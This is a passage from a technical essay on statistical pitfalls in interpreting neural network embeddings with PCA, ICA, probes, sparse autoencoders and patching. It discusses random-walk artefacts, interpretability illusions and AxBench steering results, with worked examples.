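PCA therefore selects the pattern whose running sums are largest. In a pattern that changes sign often, positive and negative scores cancel and the sums stay small. The best pattern is a single slow half-wave, cos(πt/n), which is high at the start of the walk and low at the end. The next components are cos(2πt/n), cos(3πt/n) and so on. The running sums of a curve with k half-waves are proportional to 1/k, so its variance is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has a share of

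6/(π²k²)

of the total variance. The first three components have 61%, 15% and 7%.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived these results in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* and found that they matched a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions very closely. The steps don't have to be Gaussian, but they must have a mean of zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps.

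A plot of component 2 against component 1 is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The curve arises because each position in the walk is close to the one before it, and it would look the same whatever the positions represented. Another walk would give the same parabola but in completely different directions of the space. The plot can be misread as showing a steady move from one place to another while a second property rises and then falls.

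A list of unrelated words has no such order, so the effect isn't a concern for PCA on a vocabulary. It can arise with successive versions of a model during training, or with one token's embedding across the layers of a transformer. If the layers' outputs are nearly perpendicular, the second component will peak or dip near the middle layers. This pattern alone is not evidence that the model builds up some property halfway through and then discards it.

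To study plots of training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million of them, for 1,500 steps at the start, middle and end of training. They projected the parameters randomly into 30,000 dimensions to make PCA feasible. The variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's was larger, especially at the end of training. A random walk with a constant drift also has a larger first component, because that component picks out the drift. The excess over the 61% of variance expected in the first component of a random walk is therefore evidence that training moved in a consistent direction. Random steps alone would produce the smooth curves in the other components.

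Smooth curves can still reflect a real process. In a random walk with steps of constant size, component 2 reverses direction exactly halfway through. If a process develops in stages, the turning point may instead fall at the midpoint of its development, which can be far from the midpoint in time. Researchers studying how networks develop during training report this in a few systems, although they have only partly proved that PCA should behave this way. Random steps that shrink over time would also shift the turning point, so the right comparison is with random walks whose steps have the same sizes as those in the data.

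Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, considered whether their components could be an artefact of this kind. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a spiral in the first three components. One of their arguments is that the network keeps most of its accuracy when it receives only the leading components. This supports the claim that the network relies on the span of those components. However, a smooth curve with no further meaning would also preserve the order of the numbers, and that order is itself useful for prediction.

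Their other argument is stronger. Their leading components also separated even numbers from odd ones, and smoothness alone couldn't put that split among the leading components. In an artefact, each component has its own frequency, and the slowest waves have the most variance. An even–odd split changes sign at every step, so it has the least variance of any component in a random walk. With 118 proton numbers, it would have about 5,600 times less variance than the first component.

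### Directions along which the data do not vary

Suppose the third coordinate of every embedding in a data set is 2. The table compares two directions a researcher might propose as features.

| Embedding | Score on (1, 0, 0) | Score on (1, 0, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 13 |
| (1, 4, 2) | 1 | 11 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 10 |

Scores from the second direction are all 10 higher than those from the first, so both directions rank the embeddings identically and have the same correlation with any label. But the cosine between them, the usual measure of alignment, is only 1/√26, or about 0.20.

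The general rule is short. If u is a zero-variance direction, u · x is the same number for every embedding x in the data. For any direction w and any number c,

(w + cu) · x = w · x + c(u · x)

so adding cu shifts all the scores equally. The data can't tell us what c should be.

This matters when a researcher interprets a direction by comparing it with other vectors, for example by listing the tokens that score highest on it, as researchers did with GPT-2's singular vectors. Suppose the model scores a token using the vector (0, 0, 1). Its cosine with (1, 0, 0) is zero, but its cosine with (1, 0, 5) is 0.98, so the second direction appears to represent that token. The data don't support this interpretation, because the similarity comes entirely from the added part.

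Zero-variance directions are common in small data sets. After centring, 500 embeddings span at most 499 dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, this leaves at least 269 perpendicular directions with no variance. PCA assigns them an eigenvalue of zero, and if the software returns all 768 components, the last 269 are arbitrary axes.

A linear probe can have random weights along zero-variance directions without the researcher noticing. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them by adding multiples of the embeddings. If the embeddings are centred, these changes have no component along a zero-variance direction, so the probe keeps its starting weights there unless the training method also shrinks the weights. With 500 embeddings in 768 dimensions, about 35% of the squared length of the starting weights lies in such directions. The researcher can remove this random component by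 projecting the trained probe onto the span of the centred embeddings before computing cosines or reading tokens.

A direction that is constant in one data set may vary in another. For example, a direction that separates English from French may be nearly constant if all the texts are in English. If the third coordinate represents that direction, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would rank a collection of English and French texts quite differently. Adding a direction with no variance in the data to an embedding can also affect the model's output.

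### What whitening does to small variances

A direction with a little variance is harder to recognise as a problem than one with none, and ICA's whitening step can magnify it. If a component has variance 0.0001, its standard deviation is 0.01, so whitening multiplies its scores by 100. Whitening halves the scores of a component with variance 4. The larger component had 40,000 times as much variance before whitening, but afterwards both have a variance of 1. If the small component contained only noise, ICA now searches that noise for structure just as it searches the rest of the data.

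In the extreme case, whitening erases all information about which words are similar. Suppose n words are in general position in a space with at least n − 1 dimensions, so that the centred words span n − 1 dimensions. Whitening within those dimensions gives every word a squared length of n − 1 and every pair of words a dot product of −1. All words are then equally far apart, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "parliament", whatever the original embeddings were.

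The direction towards any one of these words gives that word a score of √(n − 1) and every other word −1/√(n − 1). With 500 words, the excess kurtosis of these scores is about 495, so a method that maximises kurtosis would favour such a direction, as it would favour the newspaper components dominated by a few articles.

With many more words than dimensions, whitening does less harm, but some noise remains. Musil and Mareček explain that ICA always returns as many components as the researcher requests, so if the data contain fewer independent sources, some components hold only noise. In their 512-dimensional word embeddings, most components had a group of words far out on one side, but around 30% had only a few prominent words, scattered over both sides. They suspect that these components are the noise. Their evidence is that GPT-3.5 was better at spotting an intruder among a component's top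 words if the component was the strongest one for many words (a correlation of 0.65).

Discarding every low-variance direction isn't safe either. Suppose a property moves each embedding by +0.1 or −0.1 along some direction, and the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. The total variance is only 0.0101, but the two groups are 20 standard deviations apart. *Projection Pursuit*, an encyclopedia article on searching data for interesting views, makes a similar point with a ten-dimensional data set that has obvious structure, though none of the 45 plots of two coordinates shows it. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, a feature essential to the task explained only about 5% of the variance. Unlike noise, such a feature reappears in a new sample.

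### Searching noise for interesting shapes

Statisticians call the general version of this search projection pursuit. A program tries many directions, scores each one on how interesting the projected data look, and returns the best. "Interesting" usually means non-Gaussian, a definition that goes back to *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984), which proved that under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of this result for a fixed number of points and dimensions. *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) argues that the directions that reveal something special about a data set should therefore be the ones whose projections aren't Gaussian, and ICA is based on the same reasoning.

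The theorem is about most directions, however, and a search looks for the exceptions. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied which exceptions exist when the data are pure Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction. The answer depends on the ratio of dimensions to data points:

| Dimensions divided by data points | Projections that exist in pure noise |
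| --- | --- |
| Tends to infinity | Any distribution at all, to a close approximation |
| Tends to a fixed positive number | Some non-Gaussian distributions, depending on the ratio |
| Tends to zero | Only Gaussian ones |

They name ICA as one of the affected methods. If each projection may use only a few of the original coordinates, all the projections are Gaussian in the limit, but feature directions in embeddings usually involve many coordinates. Zhou and Montanari (2022) analyse the case in the middle row further in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*.

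When random embeddings have more dimensions than there are words, a researcher can find a direction that gives the words any scores they choose. Suppose 500 words have embeddings of pure noise in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in each. Finding a direction w that produces the chosen scores means solving 500 equations, one for each word, with 768 unknowns, so a solution exists. If the chosen scores are +1 and −1, the shortest solution has a length of about 1.37. Scaled to length 1, it gives every word a score of either +0.73 or −0.73. A plot of these scores would show two perfectly separated groups, although the embeddings contain no groups.

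Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on 50,000 words in 300 dimensions, a dimension-to-word ratio of 0.006, so by this theory the overall shape of a projection must be close to Gaussian if the data are noise. Kurtosis is less reliable because a single word can change it. In whitened Gaussian noise with n words and d dimensions, the direction towards any one word gives that word a score of about √d, which adds about d²/n to the kurtosis, or 1.8 for this dataset's size. Many ICA programs therefore use other measures of non-Gaussianity that depend less on outliers.

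### Labels that fit anything

The same count of equations applies to labels. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate up to 769 words in general position into any two groups, including groups chosen by coin toss. With about 1,500 words, it can still separate the two groups for half of all possible labellings.

Restricting the search to a few principal components reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The table shows the expected results of a linear regression on 500 words with random yes-or-no labels.

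| Components used | Variance in the labels explained | Accuracy on the same words | Accuracy on new words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 56% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 20% | 69% | 50% |
| 250 | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 499 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The regression reached 84% accuracy, which would look respectable in most papers, only because it had one free coefficient for every two words. These figures apply when the researcher chooses the components in advance. If the researcher instead picked the best 10 out of 499 after seeing the labels, those components would explain considerably more than 2%.

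### Patterns in almost any direction

Without labels, researchers rely on readers to say what a direction means. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how reliable these interpretations are. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and used the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, to give each sentence a 768-dimensional embedding. They could then list the ten highest-scoring sentences for any direction.

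Their main example is neuron 221, one coordinate of the embedding. Its top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering data set began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these data sets would have found a clear meaning, but which meaning would have depended on the data set.

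Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences ranked highest along a direction or were drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
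| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The readers rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly drawn sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But they agreed on one as often for random directions as for neurons. The numbers are small, so a true difference of 20 percentage points either way is possible. Even so, the result makes a readable list much weaker evidence for any particular direction.

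BERT places similar sentences close together, which helps explain why random directions produce patterns. The top sentences for any direction lie at the edge of the cloud of embeddings, often in the same neighbourhood, so they tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so local neighbourhoods may be only part of the explanation.

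A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the top places. The illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10%. The number of patterns found also varied by reader, from 0.56 per direction for one to 1.6 for another.

Some directions in BERT do have a consistent relation to certain words, although a list of the ten top-scoring sentences is a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by their score on each neuron and counted how often particular tokens occurred in each group. In a single data set, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of the neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.9% of the pairs did so in all four data sets, which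 would almost never happen by chance.

### Explanations of an untrained network

Language models now do much of this reading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores these language models produce depend on the network being studied having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights, which can't produce sensible text.

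For 100 learned directions from each autoencoder, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of what made the direction active. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used only the explanation to predict whether the direction was active on those tokens. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring procedure can therefore detect when there is no pattern at all, but it doesn't reliably show whether a network has learned anything.

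A network with random weights still receives real text. The word "the" enters it as the same vector every time, even if that vector is random, and the later layers preserve much of this regularity. An autoencoder can then learn a direction that is active on "the", and an explanation that describes it that way will be accurate. The finding is false only if the researcher claims that the network learned this feature.

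Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differed in how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it stayed low, and many directions responded to only one or a few tokens.

In the smallest models, random weights gave lower scores than trained ones. Heap and colleagues mention that Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in one-layer transformers, and that other researchers found autoencoders much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' own experiments cover one family of models and one collection of text. They argue that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders learn something extra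 from trained networks, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra. They did not test PCA, but the argument applies there too, since a component of a random network's embeddings could also separate common words from rare ones. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights is a useful control for any of these methods.

### Checks, and what each one rules out

A researcher can first test the eigenvalues by shuffling each column of the embedding table separately, so that each coordinate keeps its variance but loses its relation to the others. Running PCA on several hundred shuffled tables shows how large the first eigenvalue, the second and so on can become by chance. If a real eigenvalue is larger than 95% of its shuffled counterparts, uncorrelated noise is an unlikely explanation for it.

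This check fails badly for ordered data. In a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first component has about 61% of the variance, but only about 0.2% after shuffling. The walk easily passes the check despite being random, because shuffling destroys the closeness of neighbouring positions along with everything else. A better comparison for a sequence is to flip the sign of each step at random and add the steps up again. Real drift or stages should stand out from the walks this produces.

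If the eigenvalues pass, the next step is to compare the component with random directions in the same span, a control that was missing for GPT-2's singular vectors. To create a random direction, the researcher draws k random weights, uses them to combine the k components, and scales the result to length 1. If readers who label these directions blind find patterns as clear as in the original component, there is no reason to single out that component. The comparison must also account for the size of the search. Someone who chose the most readable of 960 sign patterns should compare it with the most readable of 960 random directions, because the best of 960 scores drawn from Gaussian noise is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

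Shuffling the labels tests whether a method fits the real labels better than it fits random ones. The whole procedure has to run again on each shuffled set, including the choice of k and any selection of components. If 3 of 999 shuffled sets fit at least as well as the real labels, the probability of such a good fit by chance is about (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.4%. When several rows belong to the same word, such as the forms of a dictionary word in the Polish data of Orzechowska and Baayen, they should all get the same label in each shuffle.

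Shuffling can establish that the labels have some relation to the embeddings, but not how well the direction works on words the researcher hasn't used. To measure that, the researcher fits the direction on some of the words and tests it on the others, again keeping related forms together. If the direction fits only the particular words used to find it, its accuracy on the test words will fall to chance. Accuracy may stay above chance, however, if the direction reflects a quirk of the whole word list. For example, if most of the positive words are adjectives and most of the negative ones are nouns, a direction for part of speech will predict sentiment on the test words too.

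A second data set from a different source can expose such quirks, provided that the researcher writes down the interpretation before looking at the new data. Neuron 221 would have passed a test on held-out Quora questions but failed one on Wikipedia. Failure doesn't always mean that the first finding was noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that have the same meaning throughout the space from those that have a meaning only in the region one data set occupies. A direction of the second kind can be real and reproducible within that data set, but the researcher should name the data set whenever describing the direction's meaning.

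## Tests that change the model along a direction

Most of the checks described so far examine embeddings the model has already produced. They can show that a property is readable from a direction, but a network may carry information that its later layers never use. Researchers tested four image networks by removing groups of units. The units whose removal damaged performance on a chosen target only partly overlapped with those from which a linear classifier could best read that target.

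PCA chooses the directions that rebuild the embeddings with the least error, and these may not be the directions that most affect the model's predictions. According to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), they are also the best directions for preserving the predictions if the remaining layers preserve distances and some other strict conditions hold. But real layers stretch some directions and flatten others. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, with variances 9 and 1, and the model's output is ten times the second coordinate. Discarding the first coordinate removes 90% of the variance but doesn't change any prediction.

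To find out what the network uses, researchers change an embedding along a direction w, which we can take to have length 1, and run the remaining layers on the result. There are three common ways to do this:

- Ablation removes the part of the embedding that lies along w, leaving h − (w · h)w.
- Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, giving h + αw.
- Patching replaces the embedding's score on w with the score from another text's embedding h′, giving h + (w · h′ − w · h)w.

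Researchers can also ablate everything except a few components to test whether those components are sufficient. Removing only those components tests whether they are necessary. If a network stores the same information twice, each copy is sufficient but not necessary.

### Components and neurons in AlexNet

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. In each layer, they removed the principal components one after another, starting with the largest, and measured how accurately the network still classified ImageNet photographs. They then did the same with the neurons, starting with those of highest variance. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components than when they removed neurons.

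Part of this result follows from how PCA works, because removing the first k components always removes at least as much variance as removing k neurons. In layer fc1, for example, the first 42 components hold 80% of the variance, while the same share requires the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. A comparison that removed equal amounts of variance would better show whether the components' directions matter or only the amount of variance they hold.

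Dey and colleagues also ran a study with 22 people. For each component or neuron, they chose a series of points along its direction and found the image patches whose embeddings were closest to each point. Participants saw these patches both in order and shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent transition from left to right. On average, they did better on components than on neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

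The task measures whether people can see a gradual change, which a mixture of features can also produce. If a component combined "furry" with "outdoors", its patches might range from metal objects in rooms to animals in fields, and participants could easily put them in order.

Individual neurons are stronger candidates for meaningful axes in AlexNet than they would be in the running vector of a transformer, because AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), randomly rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct concepts they detected by 80%, although the rotated layer could discriminate between images just as well. So a layer's performance can't determine which of its axes are meaningful.

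Ablation gave a less favourable result for PCA in an image generator. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a test on Stable Diffusion with the top five principal components for each of four concepts. The researchers removed one component at a time and regenerated the same images. Most components weren't easy to interpret, and removing one had no consistent effect across test images.

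### Keeping a few components in the nuclear-physics network

Kitouni and colleagues tested whether the first k principal components were sufficient for predicting properties of atomic nuclei, using networks trained on data for 3,363 nuclei. At several layers, they kept the embeddings' scores on those components, set the other scores to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart.

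Kitouni and colleagues tested changes within this span. They held all but two components at their average values, tried many combinations of values for those two, and recorded the predicted binding energy. Changing the first component mainly moved the predictions up or down together. They also fitted a helix to the spiral that the embeddings form in the first three components, and varied its shape. Lengthening the helix shifted the predictions by a constant, much like the term for a nucleus's volume in the standard formula for binding energy. Widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, which they think corresponds to the formula's penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.

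These experiments support a more specific claim about the helix than that the network uses these components. The helix's length runs along one component and its radius lies in the plane of the other two, so neither of those two needs its own name.

### Deleting singular vectors from GPT-2

The researchers who rated the singular vectors of GPT-2-medium for interpretability also deleted some of them. If a weight matrix W contains the singular vectors u and v with singular value σ, deleting the pair gives

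W′ = W − σuvᵀ

One attention head in layer 22 has a singular vector whose top tokens are about fire and another whose top tokens are about ice. The researchers gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire vector reduced the log-probability of "fire" substantially more than deleting other vectors did, and deleting the ice vector increased it. This links the vectors' top tokens to the model's output, at least for this head and prompt.

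The effect on the whole network was small. Deleting one vector from one head rarely changed what the model wrote, and the researchers suggest that many heads and layers contribute to the same task.

The test also can't rule out that the deleted vector mixes unrelated features. Suppose the fire vector and an unrelated vector for dogs have the same singular value σ. The software could then return their sum and difference, each divided by √2, on both sides of the matrix. For an input that points along the fire direction, the full head writes σ units of "fire". If we delete the pair of sums, it writes σ/2 units of "fire" and −σ/2 units of "dogs". The probability of "fire" would fall sharply, and a researcher who measured only that word would conclude that the deleted vector represented fire. Measuring the response to a prompt about dogs would reveal the mixture, because the head's output of "dogs"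 would also fall by half.

As a broader test, one reader proposed deleting all the vectors that the raters found uninterpretable, then restoring them and deleting all the interpretable ones. If the model got worse by about the same amount in both cases, the ratings would be little help in identifying which vectors the model relies on.

### Two benchmarks with different tasks

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each model and layer, they tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept were difficult cases that used a related word in another sense.

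In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method changed its embeddings. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. If the concept is bridges, a fluent answer that mentions bridges throughout but ignores the instruction is rated 2, 0 and 2, so its final score is 0.

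PCA trailed most of the other methods at both steering and detection. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average embedding of texts without the concept from the average embedding of texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

How Wu and colleagues set up PCA helps explain its result. They used the first principal component of only the examples that contain the concept, after subtracting their mean. If the concept is equally strong in all of these examples, subtracting the mean removes it, and the first component captures whatever else varies, such as topic or style. In practice the concept's strength still varies somewhat, because each embedding belongs to a single token and the concept may be active on only some tokens. Including examples without the concept would have added variance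 along the concept's direction. The benchmark therefore tests one way to get a single direction from PCA and provides little evidence about the span of the leading components.

A 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues uses PCA in a more suitable role. In its localisation task, a method has to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. PCA supplies a set of axes, and a training procedure uses labelled examples to choose which to patch. The method scores well if patching those axes changes the model's answer in the way that changing the variable should. PCA sometimes beat sparse autoencoders on this task. The variable can be spread over several components, which need not include the one with the most variance.

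Selection matters for sparse autoencoders too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 9B using the tags that users gave their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They compared how often each direction was active in a post with that post's tags, and kept the 50 best matches. They then chose the steering strength for each match from 20 candidates. With this steering, the model scored below prompting on the AxBench measure but close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning.

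The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and needed a direction for every one. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that had no good match, and they also discarded directions that a separate measure predicted would steer poorly. Even so, their result makes it hard to attribute the low AxBench scores to the autoencoder's directions alone. The same doubt applies to PCA, since a researcher could also use labels to select components.

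### The patching illusion

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how a patch can change a model's output even though the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. The direction combines a part that varies between texts but doesn't affect the output with a part that would affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

In a two-dimensional example, an embedding is (a, b), where a is 1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men, and b is always 0. The later layers don't use a, and they add b to the output. The gender information that does affect the output reaches it by another route.

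Now patch the embedding of a text about a man, (−1, 0), using a text about a woman, (1, 0), along the direction w = (1, 1)/√2. The two scores on w are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched embedding is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes b from 0 to 1, which changes the output. By the same calculation, a patch along a direction at angle θ to the first axis changes b by 2 cos θ sin θ, or sin 2θ.

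| Angle of the patched direction | New embedding | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (only a) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 15° | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 45° | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 75° | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 90° (only b) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

Neither part has any effect alone, and the equal mixture has the largest effect. A search for the direction with the largest effect would therefore find this mixture. The mixture would also pass a test of readability, because b has zero variance and adding it doesn't change how w ranks the texts. One warning sign is that the patched embedding, (0, 1), is unlike any that the model produces itself. Patching the two parts separately also reveals the problem.

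In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of *AxBench*, and several colleagues published a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, so the proposed test can reject even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team had trained and evaluated its directions.

How serious the problem is depends on the claim. The patch along w shows that one can control the output through this direction, but not that the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary text, which is usually what researchers mean when they say they have located a feature.

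Steering along a principal component partly avoids this problem. A component with non-zero variance is perpendicular to every zero-variance direction, so it can't contain a part like b. More generally, moving an embedding along component v by m standard deviations, a distance of m√λ, changes its score on any other direction φ by m√λ(v · φ). The standard deviation of that score is at least √λ|v · φ|, because component v alone contributes that much, so the score changes by at most m of its own standard deviations. A small step along a component therefore can't push the score on any single direction far outside its usual range. This no longer holds if the researcher steers with a very large α, and it applies only to texts like those used to compute the components.

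### Using gradients as well as embeddings

In 2025 two interpretability researchers argued that any method that analyses only embeddings has a fundamental weakness: it may find features that describe the data well but play no part in the model's computation, because the statistics of embeddings reflect the texts as well as the model. One of their examples is a small network that learns to compute x² from x. Its output depends on a single direction in its hidden layer, but PCA on that layer finds other directions with more variance.

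We can see the problem in a network with only two hidden units. The first unit equals x when x is positive, the second equals −x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. The output is their sum, |x|, a crude approximation to x² between −1 and 1, so the output depends only on the hidden layer's component along (1, 1).

| Inputs | First component of the hidden layer | Share of variance | Angle to (1, 1) |
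| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | (1, −1) | 80% | 90° |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | 100% | 45° |

In the first row, the first component accounts for four fifths of the variance, but ablating it would leave every output unchanged. The second row uses the same network with different inputs, which produce a different first component.

A commenter who had experimented with the x² network pointed out that PCA does recover the right direction if we apply it to gradients instead of embeddings. A gradient lists how much a small change in each hidden unit would change some later quantity. For the squared error (|x| − x²)², the gradient with respect to the two hidden units is

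2(|x| − x²) × (1, 1)

For every x, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so all the gradients lie on one line. That line is their first principal component whichever inputs we choose.

Gradients alone aren't sufficient either, because they identify directions that would affect the output even if the embeddings never vary along them. In the patching illusion example, the leading component of the embeddings is a, which varies but has no effect, and the gradients all point along b, which has an effect but doesn't vary. A feature that the model uses on ordinary texts must both vary and affect the output. A large model's output is also a nonlinear function of its embeddings, so the gradients change from text to text and can span many dimensions. Another participant in the discussion had tried to find sparse features using a related measure of effects, and described the training as brittle.

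### Steering with a mixture of features

A direction that steers a model may still combine several features. Suppose two perpendicular directions, φ₁ and φ₂, make a model's writing more formal and more polite, respectively. Their equal mixture is w = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2, so adding αw to an embedding adds about 0.71α of each feature. If a researcher measures only formality, w looks like a slightly weak formality direction, and increasing α by 41% makes it as effective as φ₁. Formality would also rise steadily with α and fall if α were negative, as it would with φ₁ alone.

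The researcher could detect the mixture by measuring politeness as well as formality, but would first have to think of measuring it. Lampinen and colleagues could check this in their small networks because they knew both features. In a language model, a researcher can at least steer with other directions from the same span and compare the side effects. If a rotation of w within that span raises formality as much as w does but has fewer side effects, w was probably a mixture.
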